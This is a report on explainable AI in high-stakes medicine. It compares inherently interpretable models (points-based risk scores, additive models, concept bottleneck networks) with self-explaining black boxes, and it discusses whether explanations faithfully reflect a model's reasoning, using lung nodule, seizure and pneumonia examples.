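# Self-explaining and inherently interpretable AI in high-stakes medicine: what each guarantees about faithfulness

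## Two proposals for explainable medical AI, and what faithfulness means

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of machine learning that tries to make a model's output understandable to its users. In medicine, those users are mostly clinicians, who have to decide whether to act on a diagnosis or risk estimate and want to know what it is based on. Researchers have proposed two broad approaches. One restricts high-stakes work to models whose computation a person can read. The other accepts models too complex to read and has them produce their own explanations, in clinical findings, rules or prose. The example of a spot on a chest scan shows how either approach can go wrong.

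### A nodule on a CT scan

A lung nodule is a small patch of denser tissue, often harmless but sometimes an early cancer. Radiologists justify suspecting a nodule by describing how it looks. *Encoding Visual Attributes in Capsules for Explainable Medical Diagnoses* (LaLonde, Torigian and Bagci, 2019) lists six attributes that radiologists use. Subtlety is how far the nodule stands out from the lung around it. Lobulation is a border that bulges into lobes. Spiculation is a border with spikes, which radiologists read as a warning of cancer. The other three are sphericity, which runs from linear to round, margin, which runs from poorly defined to sharp, and texture, which runs from non-solid to solid, as described in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée and colleagues, 2024).

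LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of scans, provides many ratings of these attributes. Armato, McLennan and colleagues (2011) describe how they built it in *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)*. Four radiologists read each of the 1,018 scans independently, then reviewed it again with the other three's anonymised marks, without having to agree. At least one radiologist marked each of 2,669 lesions as a nodule of 3 mm or more, but all four did so for only 928. The radiologists also rated these nodules for malignancy, on a scale that *Highly accurate model for prediction of lung nodule malignancy with CT scans* describes as running from 1 (highly unlikely to be cancer) to 5 (highly suspicious).

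That malignancy score is an opinion. Only 157 of the patients have confirmed diagnoses, according to *3D multi-view convolutional neural networks for lung nodule classification*, so a model trained on the scores learns to predict what radiologists suspect, which may differ from what a biopsy would find. The attribute ratings also have a problem, because the participating sites rated spiculation and lobulation on inconsistent scales in about 100 of the first 399 cases, according to The Cancer Imaging Archive, which distributes the collection. Readers differ even when they use the same scale. On other data, *Semantic CT features and differentiation model* reports kappa values for agreement between readers of 0.51 for spiculation and 0.27 for lobulation, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

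### Black boxes and explanations made afterwards

A model that scores nodules today is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers arranged in layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. Training adjusts those numbers on many examples until the network's scores come close to the radiologists'. Nobody chooses the numbers individually, and inspecting them doesn't reveal why the network gave a particular score. A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly computing which word fragments are likely to come next and adding one. It can write an answer to almost any question, including why it gave its last answer.

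Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019) defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or kept secret by its owner. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a finished black box produced by a separate method. It may be a heat map of the parts of the scan that most influenced the score, or a short list of rules fitted to imitate the network's answers. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* that such methods are attractive partly because many of them work on any already trained model.

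### Rudin's argument for models a person can read

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to a black box that is still needed. Call the black box *f* and its explanation *g*, where *g* is a simpler model that reproduces most of what *f* does. If *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every patient *x*, the hospital can use *g* alone, and *f* was interpretable all along. Suppose instead that the two agree for 90% of patients. The explanation is then wrong about the model for one patient in ten, and the clinician cannot tell whether a given patient is one of them. Rudin concludes that the clinician can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

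Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, so agreement would not be enough to show that an explanation is faithful. In Rudin's example from criminal justice, models that predict re-arrest commonly use age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the American data she worked with. An explanation fitted to such a model's outputs could therefore use race to predict them well, even though the model never used race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool in American courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Similarly, if the spiculated nodules in a hospital's scans also tend to be the large ones, a rule about spiculation will match the scores of a network that responds only to size.

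An explanation can also be accurate but contain almost no information. A heat map shows which regions of an image the network is sensitive to, but not what it does with them. Rudin shows an image whose heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

She concludes that models for high-stakes decisions should be interpretable in the first place. She says no single definition of such a model fits every purpose, but designers usually constrain its form so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the domain. For example, they might limit the number of terms or allow the risk only to rise as a given measurement rises. She also suggests that regulators could bar anyone from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

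The logical step proves somewhat less than she claims when she says that explanations "must be wrong". It applies to explanations that stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement can be true of a black box without reproducing the rest of it, for instance that this nodule's score would have dropped from 5 to 2 had its border been smooth. An explanation simpler than the model does either leave something out or contain a mistake, and the reader usually cannot tell which. This is a serious worry for a clinician, but it does not rule out partial explanations that someone has checked.

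### The Rashomon effect

Rudin's recommendation is only useful if readable models of adequate accuracy exist, and researchers dispute how often they do. Her reason for optimism is an idea she calls the Rashomon set argument. For a given dataset, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error comes within some small margin ε of the best available:

R(ε) = { *f* : error(*f*) ≤ error(best) + ε }

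Because medical datasets are finite, quite different kinds of model often perform about equally well, so the set of well-performing models is often large. Rudin argues that if this set is large and its members make diverse predictions, it probably includes functions that a simpler function can approximate, and so probably includes a simple, readable model. She offers this as a reason to expect such models and look for them, not as a guarantee that they exist, and she concedes that finding them can be computationally hard.

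Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, uses the statistician Leo Breiman's term "Rashomon effect" to mean that for any noisy dataset there are many equally accurate models with significantly different internal mechanisms. His example is a set of equally accurate networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI. The maps that researchers made to interpret these networks differed markedly from one training run to the next, even when the runs differed only in their random starting values. An explanation derived from a model's inputs and outputs alone therefore cannot show which of the many possible mechanisms the model uses, as in Rudin's race example.

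### Elton's counter-proposal

Elton, who worked on medical imaging at the US National Institutes of Health, expects complex networks to remain in use because the best systems for tasks such as computer vision are all complex networks. He points out that people trust one another even though the human brain is also a black box, partly because they can explain their decisions in terms that make sense to others. For that trust to hold, the listener must believe that the speaker is not lying and that the stated reasons correspond to the process that produced the decision. A self-explaining network should therefore give both a decision and an explanation of it, and its builders should measure whether the two are related, because without that measurement the explanation is just another prediction.

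The idea is older than neural networks. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers built expert systems, programs that applied hand-written medical knowledge. *A Digitalis Therapy Advisor with Explanations* (Swartout, 1977) describes one that advised physicians on dosing the heart drug digitalis and could explain in English its methods and how it had applied them in a given session. Swartout's later *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* explains that such programs produced explanations by translating their own code, or a trace of its execution, into English. Their explanations could describe what they did but not justify it, because the programmer's medical reasons were never written into the code. A language model asked about a nodule has nearly the opposite defect. It writes medical justifications fluently, but nothing in how it writes them ensures that they describe the computation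 that produced the score.

"Self-explaining" has since acquired two meanings. Hou and colleagues define "self-explainable" models as interpretable by nature, but their survey also includes networks that attach a text generator to the output, which need not be readable. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) applies the word to a network that explains its predictions through concepts or prototypes that a person can interpret. This report uses Elton's wider sense, in which a self-explaining model outputs a decision together with an explanation it produced itself. A model is inherently interpretable if a person can read and check its computation, or a stated part of it, which is true of some self-explaining models.

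### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that researchers had often confused. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

Suppose a network scores a nodule 5, and a text generator trained on radiologists' reports adds the explanation "Spiculated margin, solid texture; suspicious for malignancy." The nodule is spiculated and solid, so the radiologist accepts the explanation. But the network based its score on a grain in the image peculiar to the scanner at one hospital, which treats many cancers. The explanation describes the nodule correctly but misstates why the network gave it a 5. The next patient from that scanner may also get a 5 for a smooth, harmless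 nodule, and the radiologist who relied on the first explanation has no reason to expect it. Rudin cites a real example of this kind of error, in which a chest X-ray network was picking up the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking experts whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility, a point many evaluations ignore. People cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with reasons that experts wrote down in advance has the same flaw. Better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks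 when its answer is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted words, and their accuracy would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides.

They do agree with Rudin that an explanation only approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and must deviate somewhere. For this reason, they want to replace the all-or-nothing standard with a graded one, which would establish for which models, tasks and kinds of input an explanation is faithful enough to use. This would solve the problem of the 90% explanation if one could identify the 10% of cases where it is wrong. For example, an explanation that fails only on nodules under 5 mm is usable on the rest. In their view, the claim that Rudin's preferred models are "inherently interpretable" also needs verification. Researchers had said the same of attention,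 the weights by which some networks combine parts of their input, until later experiments cast doubt on it.

Researchers still have no agreed test for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes it as an open validation problem, because researchers can assess it only through proxies that rest on different assumptions and may measure different things.

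### Three questions to ask of a design

An explanation can fail in separate ways, so asking only whether a whole design is faithful is too coarse. It helps to ask whether the model must base its decision on the explanation, whether the explanation's terms mean what a clinician takes them to mean, and whether the explanation leaves out anything that affected the decision.

Whether a nodule network's malignancy score passes through its explanation depends on how the network is wired. One network might compute six attribute scores from the scan, then compute malignancy from those six scores alone. Another might compute a large set of internal features and derive both the attribute scores and the malignancy score from them in parallel. The two printouts can look identical, but only the first network's malignancy score must depend on the attribute scores shown. In the second network, the spiculation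 score could be wrong or missing without changing the malignancy score.

Whether a score means what its label says is a separate question. A number labelled "spiculation" may reflect spikes, size, or anything else that helped the network during training, but a radiologist who reads the label will assume it reflects spikes. For some attributes, there is no precise human standard for the model's score to match. Agreement among trained readers on lobulation, for example, reaches a kappa of only 0.27.

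An explanation can omit a reason because its vocabulary has no term for it. The LIDC-IDRI readers also rated calcification and internal structure, which are not among the six attributes. *Lung Nodule Classification Using Biomarkers, Volumetric Radiomics, and 3D CNNs* associates malignancy with large nodules and benignity with certain patterns of calcification. If the network used features outside the six, everything in an explanation limited to those six may be correct while the main reason is missing.

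### What kind of assurance each answer carries

An answer to any of these questions can rest on how the model is built, on an assumption, or on a test, and the difference matters for patient care.

A guarantee by construction follows from the design and needs no test on data. If a risk score is the sum of five numbers printed on a card, then the score depends on those five numbers for every patient, including patients unlike any in the training data. Jacovi and Goldberg's demand for verification is easy to satisfy because anyone can check the sum. The guarantee covers only the arithmetic, so the score can still be wrong if someone measured the inputs incorrectly.

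A conditional guarantee holds if a stated assumption is true. The network that computes malignancy from six attribute scores alone depends on those scores by construction. But its output depends on spiculation itself only if the spiculation score measures spiculation and nothing else, which requires evidence from scans. A clinician who hears that the model "reasons from spiculation" will assume that its output depends on spiculation itself, not just on a score with that name.

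A measured rate is how often explanations pass a test, and it is currently the usual kind of evidence for language models. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models had to predict a language model's answers with and without its explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and, for the best models, corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. This is evidence about the models' behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about mechanism, because a reason, like the rule about race, can help someone predict an answer without having produced it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes further and argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit explanations that language models give of themselves. A rate also describes only the cases and the test that produced it. For one patient it gives a probability at best, and perhaps not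 even that if the scan comes from a new scanner or a different hospital.

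## Risk scores and additive models for patient records

The simplest way to guarantee by construction that an explanation matches a model is to make the model small enough to print. This is practical for patient records because, unlike the pixels of a scan, most of their variables have clinical names, such as age, blood pressure or a history of seizures. An integer risk score gives each finding a few points and converts the total into a probability. An additive model has a curve for each variable and makes its prediction by adding the heights of the curves at the patient's measurements.

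### How RiskSLIM chooses the points

Doctors already use many point-based risk scores. CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke. A panel of experts chose those points. Other developers fit a logistic regression, a model that multiplies each variable by a coefficient and adds the results, and then round the coefficients to whole numbers.

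*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) shows that rounding can make a risk score's predicted probabilities less accurate. On 961 mammography cases, a five-item card made by rescaling and rounding had a calibration error of 16.2%, meaning its predicted risks differed from the observed frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. A five-item card made with RiskSLIM, the paper's method, had an error of 5.0%. The two cards ranked patients about equally well, so a developer who checked only the ranking would have missed the difference in calibration.

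RiskSLIM searches directly among whole-number cards. For patient *i*, let *x*ᵢ list the findings, and let *y*ᵢ be +1 if the event happened and −1 if it did not. The list λ holds the points for each finding plus a constant. The patient's score is *s*ᵢ = λ·*x*ᵢ, and the predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*ᵢ)). RiskSLIM looks for the λ that minimises

(1/*n*) Σ log(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ λ·*x*ᵢ)) + *C*₀‖λ‖₀

where every entry of λ must be a whole number in a permitted range, for example −5 to 5. The sum is the logistic loss. For each patient it takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the card gave to what actually happened, so confident mistakes cost a lot. ‖λ‖₀ is the number of items with non-zero points, and *C*₀ is the price of an item: an item earns its place only if it lowers the average loss by more than *C*₀. Developers can add rules of their own, such as a limit of six items or a ban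 on any card in which an earlier seizure lowers the predicted risk.

Restricting the points to whole numbers makes the search hard. The algorithm approximates the loss from below with planes, uses this to limit how good any card in a region could be, and discards regions that cannot beat the best card found so far. If the best card's loss equals the limit, the algorithm has proved that no permitted card fits the training data better. Within 20 minutes, it completed that proof for five-item cards on two of six benchmark datasets and narrowed the gap to within 10% on three more. The proof covers only the training data, so a card still needs testing on new patients.

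### Scoring a patient with 2HELPS2B

Critically ill patients can have seizures with no outward sign. An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, can reveal them, but continuous monitoring is expensive. *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (Struck, Ustun and colleagues, 2017) applied RiskSLIM to 5,427 recordings from three American hospitals to produce a six-item scorecard called 2HELPS2B.

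A hypothetical patient is unconscious after a brain haemorrhage and had a seizure on the way to hospital. Her EEG shows discharges that recur 1.5 times a second over one side of the brain, with fast activity superimposed on them.

| Item | Points available | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 | 0 |
| Periodic discharges on one side or independently on both, or rhythmic slow waves on one side | 1 | 1 |
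| Any earlier seizure | 1 | 1 |
| Sporadic epileptiform discharges | 1 | 0 |
| A periodic or rhythmic pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 | 0 |
| Superimposed fast, sharp or rhythmic activity | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 3 |

The clinician then looks up the total. The last column below gives the share of patients with that total who did have seizures.

| Total | Risk on the card | Observed (95% confidence interval) |
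|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% (2–3) |
| 1 | 12% | 12% (10–13) |
| 2 | 27% | 34% (31–37) |
| 3 | 50% | 52% (46–57) |
| 4 | 73% | 71% (63–78) |
| 5 | 88% | 84% (71–99) |
| 6 or more | over 95% | 92% (77–100) |

The card puts her risk at 50%. Its risks follow from a logistic formula with a constant of −3, in which each extra point multiplies the odds of a seizure by e, or about 2.7. Counterfactuals are easy to calculate from this formula. Without the superimposed fast activity, she would have scored 2 and her predicted risk would have been 27%. This counterfactual is faithful to the model by construction, but it may still be wrong about patients, because 27% is below the entire confidence interval for the observed seizure rate at a score of 2.

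In a later validation, Struck (2020) recommends at least 24 hours of recording for a score of 2 or more, so the doubtful point would change the patient's stated risk but not her recommended monitoring.

The people who read the EEG determine whether the items mean what a clinician takes them to mean. The three hospitals used a standard terminology, and everyone who entered data had to pass an examination in it, but definitions can still vary. Struck and colleagues give the point for superimposed activity on any of five patterns, including two that spread across both sides of the brain at once. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same item as covering only three patterns, leaving out those two. The same EEG could therefore get different totals under the two descriptions, even if the points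 are added correctly both times.

The same card's points can also come from different items in a different hospital. Hsiao and colleagues scored 670 short, routine EEGs from one intensive care unit in Taiwan. Brief rhythmic discharges, the only item worth two points, appeared in three of them. An earlier seizure appeared in 295, or 85% of the recordings that scored at least 1, so for most patients with a positive score, part of the score came from a fact already in their notes. The score still tracked risk. Among recordings that did not already show a seizure, 12% of those scoring 1 preceded a seizure within 24 hours, as did all five of those scoring 4 or more.

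### Curves in place of points

A card that gives a point for being 75 or older treats people of 74 and 76 differently and people of 76 and 96 alike. A generalized additive model avoids this by replacing the points with a curve. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used a version that also has terms for selected pairs of variables:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ)

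Here *p* is the predicted risk and β₀ is a baseline shared by all patients. Each *f*ⱼ is the curve for one variable, and each *f*ⱼₖ is a surface for a pair of variables, readable as a heat map. The pair terms capture cases where one variable changes the effect of another. In the pneumonia data described below, for example, cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients. Caruana and colleagues call this model a GA2M, and in later software it is named an explainable boosting machine.

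Training starts with a flat risk curve for each variable. The program fits a very small decision tree to the model's current errors, using only one variable, such as age. The tree splits the patients at one or a few ages and slightly raises or lowers the risk of each group. The program adds that tree to the age curve, moves to the next variable, and cycles through the variables many times. Because each tree uses only one variable, the trees for age add up to a single curve that fits on a page. The program repeats the training on random resamples of the patients and averages the results, and the spread between resamples gives the error bars. It then ranks pairs of variables by how much of the remaining error they account for and keeps as many as improve predictions on held-out patients. The pneumonia model kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs among its 46 variables.

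To predict one patient's risk of death, a reader finds the patient's value on each curve and adds the curves' heights to a baseline. In the pneumonia data, about one patient in ten died, so the baseline is roughly −2.2 on the log-odds scale. An age of 86 adds 0.35, and very low diastolic blood pressure can add 1. If the other terms cancel out, the total is −0.85 and the predicted risk is 30%. For a 45-year-old with the same blood pressure, the age curve subtracts 0.27 instead, and the risk is 19%.

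### Asthma and pneumonia

The pneumonia data come from a mid-1990s project funded by Cost-Effective HealthCare. Its researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models they could train. They also tried a less accurate program that learned readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

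According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-hand account of the project, the team asked the doctors about the rule at its next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the aggressive treatment there worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

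The rule therefore correctly described patients who had already received this care, but the predictions were meant for deciding who should receive it. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent people with asthma home without the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They worried instead about patterns that the rule learner had not revealed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got more intensive treatment, for example, a network might treat pregnancy as protective, and nobody would notice. The team therefore chose logistic regression, which also gave asthma a negative weight, but one they could find and change.

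Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on the records of 14,199 patients from the project. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, two patterns the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can set such a term to zero or redraw its graph without retraining the rest of the model.

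The asthma example is probably the best-known argument for readable models in medicine. The model only displayed the pattern, and doctors recognised it as dangerous because it contradicted what they knew. They might have accepted an equally misleading pattern that agreed with their expectations. Correcting the model also requires outside knowledge, since the records cannot show how asthma patients would have fared at home. Setting the asthma term to zero leaves any similar effect in related terms, such as the one for chronic lung disease.

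Other curves in the model had misleading labels. The database recorded blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measure that can indicate kidney damage, as 0 when nobody had measured it. The curve assigned those patients a lower risk, presumably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well. The blood urea nitrogen term thus partly reflected doctors' impressions of their patients. For heart rate, the database had a 0 for 91% of patients and no values between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal heart rate as 0.

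### What the printed terms leave open

In both designs, the printed terms add up exactly to the prediction. Clinicians may easily read more into them than that.

Users may mistake a term in the model for a cause. Caruana and colleagues say their model is not causal, and their asthma example shows what can go wrong when someone treats it as causal.

When variables overlap, the division of credit between them is partly arbitrary, so the size of a term is not a reliable measure of how much that variable matters. In a second dataset, on readmission to hospital within 30 days, one patient had a predicted risk of 93%. The largest terms were for 40 inpatient stays in total (+0.31), 19 in the past year (+0.30), 10 in the past six months (+0.28) and 4 in the past three months (+0.21). These counts are nested, because every stay in the past three months is also a stay in the past year. A model that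 put most of their combined contribution on the yearly count could make nearly the same predictions, but recent stays would then appear hardly to matter. If two variables are identical, any amount can move from one curve to the other without changing any prediction. Ustun and Rudin found the same problem in risk scores, where groups of redundant variables produced several equally good cards.

Because of the Rashomon effect, a similarly accurate model may also support a different account of the disease. The age curve in the pneumonia GA2M jumps at 67, and Caruana and colleagues wonder whether retirement explains it, through changes in activity or health insurance. They also trained a GA2M on age brackets that medical experts had drawn up and on brackets for the other continuous variables. Its AUC, a measure of ranking that the next part defines, was only about 0.01 lower. But one age bracket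 runs from 64 to 68 and the next from 69 to 72, so this model could not show a jump at 67, and a doctor who saw only this model would have had no reason to think about retirement.

The models also differ in their number of terms. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about five to nine items at once, and 2HELPS2B fits within that range. The pneumonia model has 56 terms. Caruana and colleagues would prefer to show all the terms of a model that size, but they accept that experts cannot examine every term carefully when there are many more. Their readmission model has 4,456, so they list the six that contribute most to a given patient's risk.

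For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, all six terms on the screen were drugs from the last hospital stay, most of them used to treat cancer. This is a useful hint that the cancer may be responding poorly. Together the six terms add 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of readmission by about 4.7. But the prediction is almost 5 log-odds units above the baseline, so they account for only about a third of the difference, and the rest comes from terms the clinician does not see. Only the full set of terms explains the prediction completely, so a hospital that buys an additive model for that guarantee should check whether its clinicians will see all the terms or just a short list.

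### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that an interpretable model need not be less accurate than a complex one. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful variables, such as many patient records. On such data, she says, complex models and much simpler ones often do not differ significantly in performance after good data preparation. She allows that some applications might need a complete black box, but she had not encountered one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

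The usual yardstick is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to one who did not. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Caruana and colleagues report these values on test patients:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
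| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single curves | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs (GA2M) | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees that mix variables freely, so nobody can read them as curves. The GA2M matched or beat both, which is good evidence for Rudin's view. However, the evidence comes from researchers who helped develop the method, and the figures have no confidence intervals. Logistic regression did worse, by 0.03 on readmission. On another dataset from the original pneumonia project, it reached only 0.77, against 0.86 for a neural network. How well readable models compare with unreadable ones therefore depends heavily on which readable model is tested.

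Recent benchmarks often include only a weak readable model, or none. *Accelerometry-Derived Digital Biomarkers for Cardiometabolic Risk* (2026) compares a linear regression with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, and TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. Only the regression is readable, and the paper calls it "an interpretable lower bound" on performance. TabPFN is a large neural network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. It takes in a hospital's own records along with the new patient's and predicts without further training. *TLRD* (2026) trains language models to reason over tables and compares them with two kinds of boosted trees, TabPFN, and another neural network, none of which is readable. Neither comparison can show how much performance a hospital would lose by choosing an additive model.

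The newer black boxes do sometimes beat boosted trees. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) ran TabPFN and XGBoost on 49 classification datasets, ten times each. TabPFN scored 0.854 on average and XGBoost 0.828, a difference of 0.026 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.010 to 0.047. If additive models only keep pace with boosted trees, a gap like that would count against Rudin. But the benchmark is a general one, and results on medical data are less consistent. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) includes these scores, where higher is better:

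| Dataset | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC (intensive care) | 0.819 ± 0.005 | 0.792 ± 0.010 |
| eICU (intensive care) | 0.792 ± 0.002 | 0.759 ± 0.005 |
| SUPPORT2 (seriously ill patients) | 0.981 ± 0.001 | 0.979 ± 0.001 |
| Diabetes | 0.828 ± 0.022 | 0.842 ± 0.028 |
| Heart disease | 0.885 ± 0.041 | 0.901 ± 0.029 |

The older method clearly outperforms the foundation model on both intensive care datasets. The foundation model leads on diabetes and heart disease, but by less than the stated uncertainty. The more complex model therefore does not consistently do better on hospital records. Both models are black boxes, so this comparison is only indirect evidence about interpretable models.

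The loss in performance from restricting a model is easier to measure for points cards, because developers can fit the same data with and without the restrictions. 2HELPS2B has an AUC of 0.819 (95% confidence interval 0.799 to 0.849). When Struck and colleagues removed the whole-number rule and the limit on items, the resulting model had 21 variables and an AUC of 0.837 (0.815 to 0.868). The intervals overlap, and the difference means about two more correctly ordered pairs of patients in every hundred. Ustun and Rudin later cut the card to four inputs, with extra rules about which could appear together, and the AUC was 0.801. Because that card was provably optimal on the training data, the neurologists could attribute the lower AUC to their own restrictions and decide whether a shorter card justified it.

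Rudin also objects to comparing models on a fixed dataset. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and reprocessing the data. The heart-rate curve in the pneumonia model exposed a fault of this kind, which AUC values would not have shown.

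In the asthma case, the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and received the same care, so a model that treats asthma as protective ranks their risk more accurately. Correcting the asthma term would probably lower the AUC, even though it would make the model safer for deciding whom to admit. When a black box leads by 0.02 in AUC, some of that lead may come from real physiology and some from patterns like this one, and we cannot tell from the test set how much comes from each.

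## Image models that decide through named clinical findings

The 2HELPS2B card relies on a neurologist to read the EEG and enter the findings. A points card or an additive model can use a CT scan only after its pixels have been turned into findings. A concept bottleneck model does this with a neural network. One part of the model scores the image for named findings, called concepts, and another part computes the decision from those scores alone.

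Researchers tried this for recognising faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate than these early versions. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed a simple way to turn a modern image network into a bottleneck. They resize one layer to have one unit per concept, and during training they penalise each unit for departing from the expert's label for that concept. Experts must therefore label every concept in the training images, but not in new images.

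### From scan to findings to decision

The concept predictor *g* turns an image *x* into a list of scores, ĉ = *g*(*x*). A second function *f*, often called the head, turns those scores into a prediction, ŷ = *f*(ĉ). For a lung nodule, the concepts could be the six attributes that radiologists rate. The following example uses invented numbers. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the head is a logistic formula like the one behind 2HELPS2B, except that its weights need not be whole numbers.

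| Concept (meaning of a score of 1) | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtlety (stands out clearly) | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Lobulation (marked lobes) | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Spiculation (marked spikes) | 0.90 | 3.0 | 2.70 |
| Sphericity (round) | 0.50 | −1.0 | −0.50 |
| Margin (sharp) | 0.30 | −1.5 | −0.45 |
| Texture (solid) | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The contributions add up to 3.45. Adding the constant of −2.00 gives a total *s* of 1.45, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) converts to a malignancy risk of 81%.

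The radiologist sees on the scan that the "spikes" are a small blood vessel running past the nodule. She changes the spiculation score from 0.90 to 0.10. Its contribution falls from 2.70 to 0.30, which lowers the total to −0.95 and the risk to 28%. Researchers call this a test-time intervention. It needs no retraining and shows her exactly how much the false spikes had added.

The correction works because the model's design guarantees that the decision depends on the image only through the six scores. Two scans with the same scores always get the same risk, however different they look. A network with two parallel branches has no such guarantee.

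As in an additive model, a concept that changes the prediction does not necessarily cause the disease. In an example from Koh and colleagues, entering the correct amount of swelling could improve the model's prediction of how severe a patient's arthritis is, although reducing the swelling itself would not change the arthritis.

### Three ways to train the two parts

In independent training, developers train the concept predictor to match the experts' concept labels, and separately train the head on those same labels. The head receives predicted scores only when the model is in use. In sequential training, they train the concept predictor first and then train the head on its predicted scores, which lets the head adjust to the predictor's usual errors. In joint training, they train both parts at once to minimise

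error in the decision + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. As λ approaches 0, the model turns into an ordinary network with concept names attached to one of its layers and nothing to enforce them.

The architecture is the same under all three training methods, so the guarantee is too, but training affects what the scores can come to mean. An independently trained head is trained only on true findings, so it cannot have learned to use anything else the scores contain. A sequentially trained head can use any extra information that happens to be in the scores. Joint training also rewards the concept predictor for putting extra information into the scores whenever that improves the decision.

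### The knee X-ray experiment

Koh and colleagues tested all three on 36,369 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research collection. The model predicted the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a radiologist's rating of how severe the arthritis is, which ran from 0 to 3 in their version. The ten concepts included narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs and calcification. They also used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The knee column below gives the root-mean-square error in grades, which measures the typical size of a mistake.

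| Model | Knee X-rays: error in grades | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the X-rays did about as well as the standard network trained on all of them. On the bird images, the independent and sequential models made clearly more mistakes than the standard network, and joint training removed most of that difference.

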